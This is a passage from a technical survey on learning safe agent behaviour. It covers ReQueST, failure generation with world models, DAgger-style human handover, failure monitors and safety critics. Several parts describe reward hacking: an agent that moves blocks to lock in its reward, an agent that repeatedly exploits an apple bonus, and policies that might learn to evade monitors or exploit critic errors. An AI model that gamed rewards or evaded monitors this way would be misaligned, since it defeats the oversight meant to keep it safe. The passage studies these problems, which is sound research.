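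The finished agent sampled 128 random action sequences, each 100 steps long, and used the simulator and reward model to predict how each would turn out. It carried out the first 50 actions of the sequence with the highest predicted reward, then planned again. Choosing the best of so many predictions is prone to the optimizer's curse, in which the top-scoring option tends to be one whose score is too high. Planning was also slow, and an episode of about 15 seconds took 15 minutes on 50 machines.

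In the cliff version, ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events in training than ordinary reinforcement learning. All of ReQueST's unsafe events were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. The ordinary agent fell off the edge more than 900 times, even in the best case, before it learned not to. But it eventually ate all three apples, while the ReQueST agent averaged two. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell in about half of its episodes.

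When the blocks were present, the ordinary agent pushed them as far apart as it could. This fixed its reward at a high value, and it barely learned to collect apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task. It got its rewards from the reward model, so it gained nothing by moving the blocks.

The researchers then removed every trajectory with an unsafe event from the simulator's data, retrained the simulator, and collected new human feedback on the clips it produced. The agent's safety did not change significantly, which is encouraging because it means that training the system doesn't require real accidents. This is probably because contractors gave the lowest score as soon as the agent got too close to the cliff edge, so the reward model could learn to penalize approaching the edge without any examples of falls.

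It is less clear how much the optimized clips contributed. Rahtz and colleagues trained on different amounts of feedback and found that performance leveled off at around 250 clips, but these subsets mixed random and optimized clips.

The agent also found an exploit that the queries had not caught. The researchers had added a hand-written bonus for eating an apple, which triggered when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, as it does when an apple disappears. The agent sometimes walked up to an apple, then repeatedly turned sharply away and looked back, collecting the bonus each time. The query optimizer had maximized the learned reward without the bonus, so its search did not favor this behavior. Searching for exploits in advance works only if the search uses the same score that the agent will later maximize.

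The researchers also couldn't tell from the simulator alone whether an agent was ready. The simulator wasn't accurate enough over a whole episode, and the reward model's error on held-out clips predicted the agent's behavior poorly. So they chose the reward model's settings by how well agents performed in the "real" environment, which they acknowledge would not be possible in a real-world task.

### What the simulator can't show and the person can't see

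ReQueST can find only the errors that its simulator can depict. If the simulator's training data contains no black ice, optimization can't produce a clip of a car sliding on it. Even familiar scenes could go wrong in the 3D test. Apples sometimes flickered in and out of existence, and long clips sometimes dissolved into a jumble of colors. Contractors had instructions to give a neutral score when a clip was too blurry to follow. This is reasonable for labeling, but it trains the reward model to treat whatever the simulator can't draw as harmless.

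Learning without accidents also requires states that look dangerous but stop just short of an accident. An agent can approach the edge of a cliff without falling, but a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor is safe until it opens its gripper. For such cases, Rahtz and colleagues suggest training the simulator on plastic cups in the hope that what it learns will also apply to porcelain ones.

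The person must also recognize the danger when they see it. In the block version this was simple, because the contractors had been told not to touch the red blocks and didn't have to work out that moving a block would corrupt the reward. The experiment therefore shows that people can pass on a rule they already know, but gives little evidence about whether they would notice an unfamiliar kind of tampering. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future AI systems may tamper in ways that people can't recognize.

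### Letting the person cause the accidents

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) reran ReQueST on the racing game with real users and found it slow. Generating a 50-step query took more than three minutes. The best ReQueST model needed 75 queries, so the user waited about four hours and spent another 102 minutes labeling.

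Their alternative is to let the user drive inside the simulator for about five minutes and deliberately go off the road. With the same kind of labels, this gave a somewhat higher average score than ReQueST (p = 0.06) but did not change how often the car drove on the grass. The car drove on the grass less often when users instead compared pairs of clips and said whether either was unsafe, and training gave those answers more weight. This car slowed down for turns and scored lower on the game than the best version without safety answers.

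The human driver's clips were more varied overall, but ReQueST's covered a few regions that the driver never visited. Kazantzidis and colleagues regard these regions as rare situations that the agent doesn't need to prioritize, but rare situations may matter most for a safety filter. A human driver also doesn't know where the reward model is wrong, so can't target its mistakes as an optimizer can. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest following the human's drive with a few rounds of optimized queries.

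The reward model had also learned some shortcuts. Changing the color of either the road or the grass did little harm, but changing both significantly reduced performance, probably because the model had learned to associate gray with safe and green with unsafe.

### Generating rare hazards with modern world models

Simulators have improved a great deal since 2022. Large learned simulators, called *world models*, can now generate realistic video of the results of a robot's actions, and several groups use them to produce examples of failures that are hard to collect.

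In *FailureGen*, Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026) report the most direct test for a filter. They took the robot's movements from recorded failures, such as dropping a reel during a handover, and used a world model to show the same movements in recordings of successful runs. This produced 75 usable failure clips, which more than doubled the number of positive training examples for a failure detector. They then tested the detector on real recordings from a separate session.

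| | Real data only | Real and generated data |
|---|---|---|
| Failures detected | 28 of 36 | 33 of 36 |
| Clean episodes with a false alarm | 5 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average precision | 0.41 | 0.51 |

The detector raised no false alarms in 41 episodes, but with so few episodes the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. The team also corrected some test labels after inspecting false alarms, which may have made the results look better. The detector recognizes a failure that is already under way, so it can't prevent the failure by itself. The method needs recorded failures, so it can put a known accident in a new setting but isn't designed to discover new kinds of accident.

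*Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026) instead starts from successful demonstrations and alters the actions. Automatic checks discarded 41.9% of the generated clips as unrealistic, leaving over 120,000 pairs of a failure and its correction. A model trained on these pairs proposed the right correction 81.3% of the time, up from 19.7%.

*StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) keeps the robot's actions fixed and searches over how the world might respond, whereas ReQueST searches over what the agent might do. A video world model generates a future from random noise, and different noise gives a different future. *StressDream* adjusts the noise until a vision-language model, which replaces ReQueST's human judge, detects a given event in the video, such as coffee beans spilling. A second term in the objective keeps the noise statistically ordinary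 so that the video stays plausible.

With this method, the world model predicted 94 of 100 recorded robot failures, up from 54. The test included no successful runs, so it couldn't measure false alarms, but in a simpler test with known physics the method rarely invented impossible failures. The researchers also used the method to improve a robot policy by giving less weight to successful demonstrations that could plausibly have gone wrong. The policy's success rate rose from 39% to 71%.

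Accidents that a video model predicts can also happen in the real world. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), researchers edited hazards into scenes and had a video model predict what a robot would do. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a block quickly, and when told to close a laptop, it closed it with scissors still inside. The researchers saw the same unsafe behavior when they recreated the scenes with real props.

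Better video has not removed ReQueST's basic limit. Seo and colleagues could not steer a driving model that had never trained on collisions into showing one. Training data without failures can also make a simulator predict success too often. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that one robot world model predicted success for about 80% of the action sequences that had failed when run.

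## Robots that detect trouble and call a human

A robot at work will run into situations that nobody thought to simulate, and it can then hand control to a person. Methods for doing this come mostly from *imitation learning*, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions instead of learning from rewards. Training doesn't reward such a policy for fooling an alarm, but the policy does drift away from the situations the expert recorded. For example, a small steering error takes a car slightly closer to the edge of the road than the expert ever drove. The policy has no examples of what to do there, so its next error is likely to be bigger.

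### How small errors add up

Suppose a task lasts T steps and a policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. The chance that its first mistake comes at any given step is at most ε. After that mistake, it may enter unfamiliar states and get every remaining step wrong, making up to T more mistakes. Summed over all T steps, the average could be as high as T²ε mistakes per run. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors didn't compound.

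Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each state.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and return to step 2.

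The training data thus include the states that the policy itself visits. The policy's extra cost over the expert's is now at most about uTε, where ε is the policy's error rate on those states. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover at a cost of 2, the bound in the example above is 0.2 instead of 10. But if a single wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

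In a kart racing game with a track that floats in space, a policy trained only on a human's laps kept falling off. More laps didn't help, because they were all similar and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a policy trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against one. DAgger taught it to get free.

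The kart had to fall, or nearly fall, before anyone could label those states. A fall does no harm in a game, but with a real car someone has to take over before the crash.

### Who decides when the human takes over

One option is to let the human decide when to take over. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that people also give better labels this way. In DAgger, the expert's steering may affect the car only occasionally or not at all, and people steer badly without feedback. In HG-DAgger, the human takes control when the car seems to be in danger and keeps it until the car is safe again. The policy learns from these recoveries.

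The method also produces an alarm threshold. The policy is an ensemble of networks, and their disagreement about the next action serves as a measure of doubt. The system records the doubt at each human takeover and sets the threshold to the average of the last quarter of these values, which come from the most fully trained policies.

Kelly and colleagues tested this threshold on a simulated two-lane road with parked cars to weave around. The policy had about one collision per 1,650 meters when it started in states below the threshold, and one per 130 meters when it started in states above it. The threshold clearly separates safer states from more dangerous ones, but a collision every mile is still a poor safety record. The threshold also depends on when the driver noticed a problem, which may be later than an ideal alarm would sound. The experiment used the threshold only to sort states,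 not to trigger a handover.

A human who decides when to step in has to watch the whole time. In *robot-gated* methods, software decides instead. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, which trains a second network to predict whether the policy's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. When it predicts that, the expert drives. The expert in the paper's racing simulator was a scripted driver with full knowledge of the road, so it could take over instantly and never got tired.

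Even the first policy, trained only on demonstrations, drove the test tracks without trouble when this network could hand control to the expert. The expert drove 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic. After three more rounds of training, the policy could drive alone. Unlike the Road Runner blocker, which is frozen, SafeDAgger's safety network is retrained after every round, so it adapts as the policy changes.

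However, the size of the difference from the expert is only a rough guide to danger, because a large difference may be harmless on an empty road and a small one may cause a crash next to another car. Zhang and Cho also compared only steering, not braking.

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) added a check on the policy's confidence. According to *CubeDAgger* (2025), this method lets the policy act only if its average action is close to the expert's and the ensemble's disagreement is small. The expert has to supply an action at every step, which avoids any delay when control switches but doesn't save the expert any work.

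Frequent handovers are a burden too, since each one interrupts whatever else the person is doing. In *LazyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) modified SafeDAgger to switch less often between robot and human control. This cut switches by an average of 60% in three simulated tasks without making the policy worse.

### Asking for help within a budget

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the supervisor decide how often the robot may ask for help. The method computes two scores for each state.

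The *novelty* score again measures ensemble disagreement. Several copies of the policy train on different random samples of the human's data, and the score is the variance of their proposed actions, averaged over the components of the action.

The *risk* score covers states that are familiar but difficult, such as when a robot lowers a ring over a peg. The risk is 1 − Q(s, a), where the network Q estimates the chance of eventually reaching the goal after taking action a in state s, with later success counting for less. The network's training target is 1 if the robot is at the goal, and otherwise γ times the network's own estimate for the next state and the policy's next action, where γ is slightly below 1.

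The discount makes this risk higher when the goal is farther away, so it is not quite a probability of failure. With γ = 0.99, a robot that is certain to succeed in 50 steps has a Q of about 0.61, and therefore a risk of about 0.39.

The robot calls the human if either the novelty score or the risk score is above its threshold. The rule needs the novelty score because the risk network is reliable only near its training data. The human hands control back when the policy's proposed action is close to the human's own and the risk is below a second, lower threshold. The gap between the two risk thresholds prevents control from switching back and forth.

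The thresholds for calling a human depend on how often the supervisor wants interventions to start. If the target is about 1% of time steps, the novelty and risk thresholds are each set at the 99th percentile of that score over the states the robot has visited. Either score can trigger a call, so the total can reach about 2%. In the main experiment, novelty triggered a call in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%.

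This kind of budget limits the human's workload but not the number of misses. If 5% of the robot's states are dangerous, calling the human in 1% or 2% of steps may not be enough, however good the scores are. If danger is rare, many of the calls will be unnecessary.

### Did the robot ask at the right times?

In the main test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. Each policy started with 30 human demonstrations, and the interactive methods then trained for 10,000 steps. Human actions in the table are averages over successful training episodes.

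| Method | Successes alone | Successes with help | Human actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 24 of 100 | not tested | none |
| SafeDAgger | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 | 19.8 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 | 13.2 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 20.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 43.6 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 35.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 7.8 |

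ThriftyDAgger produced the best policy, but it used more than twice as many human actions as the other methods. The amount of data can't fully explain its advantage, since the version without novelty had nearly as many human actions and did much worse.

The successes with help are a better test of the alarm, because the robot then fails mainly when it doesn't call in time or takes control back too early. Removing novelty reduced these successes far more than removing risk did. The score of 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%.

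In a user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session, compared with 5.1 for LazyDAgger and 3.0 for SafeDAgger. Participants also matched more pairs of cards (33.0, compared with 20.9 and 17.7) and had fewer interruptions. When participants had no card game and instead watched all three robots, deciding for themselves when to step in, the robots completed 5.1 tasks, fewer than with ThriftyDAgger's requests for help.

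Hoque and colleagues also had a surgical robot route a cable around four pegs. Without human help, the ThriftyDAgger policy succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and the HG-DAgger policy in 10 of 15, a difference too small to show that either is better. With human help, both succeeded every time.

Newer methods refine the rule for when to ask for help. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) proposes a rule that adapts, and *CubeDAgger* builds on EnsembleDAgger for systems that keep moving, where switching control at the wrong moment is risky. The intervener that Lin and colleagues trained goes further by doing most of the rescuing itself.

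### Monitors for modern robot policies

Many recent robot policies are generative models. They sample a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few, and then sample again. Such a policy may go left around an obstacle on one run and right on another, both correctly. High variance in its actions is therefore a poor sign of trouble. Researchers have looked for other scores, preferably ones that need no recordings of failures.

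Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, measured whether the policy keeps changing its plan. At each step, the monitor samples many plans and computes how much their distribution differs from the previous step's over the period both cover. It adds up these differences over the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs, which is meant to limit false alarms to 5% on runs of the same kind.

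In a simulated task where two robots close a box, this score detected 99% of failures, with false alarms on 6% of successful runs. About half the test runs used boxes of unfamiliar sizes, and the policy still closed 41% of those. Monitors that compared camera images with earlier successful runs raised an alarm on every one of these successes. They had correctly detected that the box was new, but the policy could still close it.

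The consistency score can miss failures in which the robot's planned actions stay consistent, such as when it steadily puts an object in the wrong place. On tests dominated by such failures, the score detected only 44%. Agia and colleagues therefore added a vision-language model that watches the video and judges whether the robot is making progress. Together the two detected 93%, but the false alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points.

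They also tried the combination on a real robot pushing a chair, where it detected all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs. The consistency score alone detected 8 of the failures. Its threshold came from only 10 successful runs, too few to guarantee a 5% false-alarm rate, because a new successful run has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring higher than all 10 of them.

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) instead detect failures from the robot's observations. Their best score uses a network trained to turn observations from successful demonstrations into standard random noise. The network maps each new observation to a point, and the score is that point's squared distance from the origin. If the score is much higher than is normal for such noise, the observation is probably unlike the training data.

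Their threshold changes during a run, because a score that is normal while the robot grasps an object might be a sign of trouble while it moves through empty space. A conformal method sets the threshold from successful runs, again with a target of 5% false alarms.

They tested nine scores on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. At 76%, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to 48%, so if false alarms had stayed at the intended 5%, the monitor would have missed 43% of failures. These averages use the best score in each case, so they are optimistic for anyone who has to choose a score in advance.

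The false-alarm guarantee did not hold when conditions changed. On the real robots, thresholds calibrated under familiar conditions sometimes led to alarms on nearly every run in new conditions, including successful runs. Xu and colleagues got better results by recalibrating in each new setting, but that requires successful runs from that setting, which would be hard to get if the robot had just entered it unexpectedly.

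In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) used a small world model that predicts what the robot's cameras will show next and how uncertain that prediction is. They trained it only on successful runs, so its uncertainty should increase when something unusual happens. The monitor smooths this uncertainty over time and compares its peak with a threshold set at the 85th percentile of normal runs.

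On a two-armed robot plugging in data center cables, the monitor detected 95.1% of failures and raised false alarms on 12.1% of normal runs. The noise-based score from Xu and colleagues detected 91.3% of the same failures. The test had only nine failures and seven normal runs, which the researchers reused with 32 different calibration splits. Each failure accounts for 11 percentage points of the detection rate, so the 3.8-point gap between the methods is about a third of one failure. Even if the monitor had detected all nine failures every time, its true miss rate could be as high as 28%.

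None of these monitors was tested against a policy that was learning to avoid it. Agia et al. and Xu et al. tested fixed policies and changed the conditions around them, for example by moving a camera or crumpling a towel. The cable test had no learned policy, because a technician controlled the robot from more than 7,000 miles away. The results are therefore evidence about drift. A robot trained with a reward for finishing without an alarm might learn to fail calmly, and the consistency score already misses more than half of calm failures.

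### How early does the alarm come?

A person can prevent a failure only if the alarm leaves enough time to notice it, understand the situation and correct it. None of the three monitor papers measures this lead time between the alarm and the failure. Agia et al. and Xu et al. report the time from the start of the run to the alarm, which gives little indication of how much time was left.

On the chair task, the combined monitor raised its alarm after 9.6 seconds on average. Agia and colleagues say their method detects failures as they occur and doesn't aim to predict them. The vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to answer a query, a delay they consider acceptable for a robot that is stuck but not for one about to hit something.

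Adding up a score over a whole run can also delay the alarm. The threshold is close to the highest total that a successful run normally reaches by its end. A failing run that accumulates inconsistency twice as fast as such a run triggers the alarm about halfway through the normal duration, while one that accumulates it only slightly faster triggers the alarm near the end.

When Xu and colleagues tested the consistency score on placing a square nut on a rod, successful runs took 151 steps on average, but the alarm came after 352 steps. With a threshold that changed over time, the alarm came after 119 steps. Their own score usually raised the alarm sooner, but in the examples they show, it jumped when the failure had already happened: the nut had slipped out of the gripper, or the robot had dropped a hammer.

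Ward and colleagues give one example of a real early warning. The robot was pulling at a cable that was already plugged in, and the uncertainty rose sharply before the grippers dropped the cable. But the uncertainty also rose during harmless attempts to grab a cable, and it returned to normal once the dropped cable was out of view. *MAIA* (2026), which cites this work, aims to anticipate anomalies in tasks that involve physical contact.

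Zhang and Cho built some lead time into their alarm by training a version of the safety network to predict the policy's deviation one second ahead. This version worked about as well as the original. One second is plenty of time for a scripted driver to take over, but probably not for a person who was looking elsewhere. At 50 mph, a car covers about 22 meters in that time.

ThriftyDAgger could rely on slower help because its robots could wait. In the user study, they sat idle for an average of 26 time steps, and waiting did not worsen problems such as a ring stuck against a peg. A fast-moving car or a robot in mid-stride can't pause like this, so it needs a fallback that acts immediately, such as the learned fallbacks in some safety filters.

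The factor u in the DAgger bound describes the same limit. It is small while the expert can still recover from the policy's mistake. Calling the expert doesn't help once recovery is impossible, as with the car sliding toward a wall on ice.

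## Safety critics that estimate the risk of failure

Most of the robot monitors above raised an alarm once a failure was under way. A safety critic should warn earlier, because its score, Q(s, a), estimates how likely the agent is to fail later if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. People only need to label the failures, such as falls, and training works backward from these to estimate the risk of the steps that led to them.

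### Working backward from logged failures

Let I(s) be 1 if state s is a failure and 0 otherwise. The critic should satisfy a Bellman equation, which defines the risk at one step through the risk at the next:

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)].

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the policy's next action, E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ is a discount factor below 1. In a failure state, Q is 1 and the episode ends. In any other state, Q is γ times the expected risk one step later. For each logged step, training computes the right-hand side using the network's own estimate for the next step, then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. Over many passes, the 1 at each failure spreads back through the steps before it. The filter then blocks any action whose Q is above a threshold.

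Because of the discount, a failure that is certain to happen in k steps gets a risk of γ^k. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) used a default γ of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1. With these values, the filter blocks an action that makes failure certain in six steps (risk 0.12) but allows one that makes it certain in seven (risk 0.08). If the robot needs more than six steps to save itself, the filter acts too late, even with a perfect critic. ThriftyDAgger's risk score had the opposite bias, because it discounted success and so made distant goals look risky.

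A larger γ gives more warning but makes safe and unsafe states harder to tell apart. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) plotted their critic for several values of γ and found that when γ was too high, the estimated risk spread over too much of the map.

In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) instead make the penalty for a failure grow over the episode at the same rate as discounting shrinks it. In theory, a state's value is then above zero if the agent can still stay safe and below zero if failure is unavoidable. Their learned values were less accurate than the theory predicts, so they raised the cutoff above zero as a safety margin.

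### Practicing where failure is cheap

Srinivasan and colleagues' method, safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning (SQRL), has two phases. In pre-training, the policy and the critic learn together on an easier version of the task, in a setting where failures are acceptable, such as a simulator. In fine-tuning, the agent learns the real task while the critic filters its actions.

SQRL trains the critic on recent runs in which the critic was already filtering actions. If it learned from everything the agent had ever done, it would rate even careful actions as dangerous, because reckless ones often followed them early in training. During practice, the agent also prefers actions just under the threshold, which gives the critic more data near the boundary between safe and unsafe.

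During fine-tuning, the policy proposes several actions at each step. The filter discards those whose estimated risk is above the threshold and picks one of the rest, favoring actions that the policy rates as likely. If none passes, it runs the one with the lowest estimated risk. In the experiments, this fallback usually steadied the robot but left it unable to earn much more reward in that episode.

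There were three simulated tasks:

- An agent with unsteady steps had to reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or taking a longer way around. With SQRL it fell in 1% of the time while learning.
- A four-legged robot practiced walking at 0.3 meters per second and then had to learn to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, and an ordinary agent with the same practice but no critic fell about three times as often.
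- A robot hand practiced quarter turns of a cube and then had to turn it an eighth further. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but the ordinary agent got better at the task.

The threshold controlled how much risk the agent took. On the lava map, the agent took the long way around at a threshold of 0.05 and crossed the bridge at 0.2.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy during fine-tuning keeps its discounted risk below the threshold. The proof assumes that the critic is exact and that the practice data cover every state and action the agent later encounters. But the real task differs from practice by design, and a robot that has only walked slowly has little data on how it loses its balance at higher speed. The paper leaves out-of-distribution queries to the critic for future work. The remaining falls could come from such queries, from the short warning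 time, or from states with no safe action left, and the experiments don't separate these causes.

Fine-tuning also penalizes the policy for the risk the critic estimates. The policy can reduce this penalty by acting more safely or by shifting toward actions whose risk the critic underestimates. This problem is milder than in the Road Runner case, because a fall ends the episode and earns nothing.

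### A separate policy for getting back to safety

Recovery RL uses two policies. A task policy learns only to earn reward. A recovery policy learns only to minimize the critic's estimate of risk, and it takes over when the critic rates the task policy's proposed action as too risky.

The critic and the recovery policy are first trained on logged failures, which the researchers produced deliberately by placing the agent at various points and steering it into the nearest obstacle. For a task where a robot arm had to lift one block without toppling others, they used 20,000 logged steps, 363 of which showed a violation. A log of only 1,000 steps worked about as well. Skipping this early training hurt performance badly, while freezing the critic and recovery policy after the early training did much less harm.

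Thananjeyan and colleagues score each method by dividing its successes by its violations, after adding 1 to each. On this measure, Recovery RL was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in simulation, and 3 times better on a surgical robot avoiding obstacles. The ratio suits failures that lead to delays or repairs, but not catastrophes in Christiano's sense, because enough successes can offset any number of violations.

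The paper also reports how often the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. This separates violations where the critic had flagged the danger, though perhaps too late, from those where it had failed to flag it.

| Task | Simple recovery policy | Recovery by planning ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze, from images | 72% | 58% |
| Lifting a block | 95% | 98% |
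| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot, from images | 0% | not tested |

In the simpler simulated tasks, the critic usually detected the danger, but the recovery policy couldn't prevent the violation. On the physical robot, the critic missed every violation. In simulation with a moving obstacle, it missed 73% of violations when recovery used planning.

The recovery policy is optimized only for a low risk estimate, which also favors actions whose risk the critic underestimates. In the block-lifting tasks, a recovery policy that planned ahead with a learned dynamics model did much better than one trained directly to minimize the critic's estimate. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates better for errors in the critic.

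The block-lifting tasks may also give the agent an incentive to fail. The agent gets −1 per step until it lifts the block, and a violation ends the episode with no further penalty. If the training code follows this description, toppling a block at once earns a higher return than lifting the right one slowly. Training would then reward the task policy for finding violations that the critic misses, as the Road Runner agent did.

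### How picking the safest-looking action goes wrong

A filter that compares several actions can let dangerous ones through because of the optimizer's curse, even if the policy isn't steering toward failure. Suppose an agent has ten possible actions, each with a true risk of 0.10, and the limit is 0.05, so the filter should block all of them. The critic's estimates are right on average but have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05.

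Suppose a critic scores ten actions, each with a true failure risk of 0.10, and the filter allows any action whose estimated risk is at most 0.05. If the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, each action has a 16% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.84^10, or about 82%, even though every action has twice the allowed risk. The lowest of the ten errors averages 1.54 standard deviations below zero, so the lowest estimate averages 0.10 − 1.54 × 0.05, or about 0.02.

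Picking the action with the lowest estimate has nearly the same effect as sampling until an action passes, because under either rule a single underestimate can let an action through. Real critics tend to make similar errors on similar actions, which weakens the effect. If all ten estimates shared the same error, the chance that at least one action passes would fall back to 16%, but whenever one passed, all ten would.

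Recovery RL trains two critics and uses the higher risk estimate, so an unsafe action passes only if both estimates are too low. If the critics' errors are independent, this reduces the chance that at least one of the ten actions passes from 82% to 23%. Averaging five such critics instead reduces it to 12%.

### Raising the estimates for unfamiliar actions

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, change the training itself so that the critic errs on the side of danger. To the usual squared Bellman error they add the term

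α · (average Q over logged actions − average Q over the current policy's actions).

Minimizing this loss lowers the estimated risk of actions in the log and raises it for actions that the policy now prefers. The two averages cancel if the policy's actions match those in the log, but if the policy shifts to actions that are rare in the log, their estimated risk rises. The weight α controls the strength of this effect.

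The paper then bounds the chance that the policy fails after an update. With high probability,

P(failure) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε/(1 − γ)².

χ is the failure rate that the designer allows, and ζ is the error from measuring past failures on a limited sample. Δ is how much the critic overestimates risk on average, so a more pessimistic critic lowers the bound. The last term is the price of changing the policy, where δ limits the size of each update and ε is the largest average change in risk that the new policy's actions cause in any state.

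With the paper's settings, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 times ε. The paper's only general limit on ε is 2. For the formula to guarantee the allowed failure rate when ε is 2, the critic would have to overestimate risk by about 28 on average, but its estimates can't exceed 1. The formula explains why small updates and pessimism help, but it doesn't prove that these agents were safe.

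In five simulated robot tasks, the method reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-learning methods, with similar or better task reward. A baseline with an ensemble of 20 critics also got close to zero failures, but later in training. Even when the allowed failure rate was zero, agents failed quite a few times early on, while the critic was still inaccurate. Stricter limits made the agents learn their tasks more slowly. Changing α from 0.05 to 5 made almost no difference, so it is somewhat unclear how much of the improvement came from the conservative term.

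The filter in these experiments is also a real case of the ten-action example. At each step it samples up to 100 actions and runs the one with the lowest estimated risk. The threshold is (1 − γ) times the allowed failure rate minus the most recent failure rate. With an allowed rate of 3%, the threshold is at most 0.0003, and it is negative if the agent has recently failed more often than allowed. So the threshold probably has little effect, and most of the protection comes from picking the minimum of 100 noisy estimates. Conservative training helps only if it raises the estimates that are too low more than it raises the others.

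### Adding a margin where critics disagree

An ensemble can provide a different margin for each action. The filter averages several critics' estimates and adds a multiple of their spread, which gives an *upper confidence bound* on the risk. In the ten-action example, suppose five critics have independent errors and the filter adds one standard deviation, 0.05. The bound for each action is then about 0.15, and practically none passes the limit of 0.05. But the filter also rejects more actions that should pass. An action with a true risk of 0.03 passes 66% of the time with a single critic, but only 9% of the time with the bound.

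*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, October 2026) applies a related idea to a simulated four-legged robot. Its critic predicts whether the robot will stay up for the next H steps. The critic learns from recorded runs, in which a step counts as unsafe if the robot fell within the next H steps, so its training targets don't depend on its own estimates, as they would with the Bellman recursion. Like Lipton and colleagues' fear model, the system stores safe and unsafe steps separately, and it draws 80% of each training batch from the unsafe ones.

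Five critics each estimate the chance of staying up, and the filter averages the lowest two estimates, the most pessimistic 40%. It then changes the action only as much as needed to keep predicted safety from dropping too fast.

The researchers trained the critic on flat ground and tested it on flat and uneven ground, with pushes twice as strong as in training. They compared it with a fall predictor modeled on SafeFall, an earlier system for humanoid robots.

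| | Ju and colleagues' critic | SafeFall predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, flat ground | 8.0% | 16.8% |
| Misses, uneven ground | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| False alarms, flat ground | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| False alarms, uneven ground | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Warning before a fall, flat ground | 0.60 s | 0.24 s |
| Warning before a fall, uneven ground | 0.50 s | 0.34 s |

The new critic misses fewer falls and warns earlier, but it raises about five times as many false alarms. Its miss rate also more than doubles on ground it wasn't trained on, even with the pessimistic average. The paper reports an overall accuracy of only 62% on flat ground and 58% on uneven ground, which is hard to reconcile with such low error rates.

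When the filter controlled the robot, the success rate fell as pushes became more frequent, but it stayed higher than for the same kind of policy with no filter or with a filter that looks only one step ahead. The average reward was also higher, because a robot that falls stops collecting reward. Looking 25 steps ahead, or half a second, worked best overall. With a 50-step horizon, the critic was harder to train and too cautious on unfamiliar ground, which lowered the reward and sometimes the success rate. With a one-step horizon, the robot fell more often under strong disturbances.

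The filter is allowed to relax its safety constraint, and the penalty for doing so is smaller when the critics disagree more. Ju and colleagues want to avoid large corrections based on unreliable estimates, but this works against the pessimism by weakening the filter in unfamiliar states. With their settings the effect is probably small, unless the critic's estimate barely changes with the action.

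### Never asking about unseen actions

Some critics estimate the risk under the best possible behavior instead of the current policy. Their recursion uses the lowest estimate over all next actions, which brings the selection problem into training. If the critic underestimates the risk of an action that never appears in the data, taking the minimum selects that estimate, and the recursion passes it back to earlier states. The data contains no outcome for that action that could correct the error.

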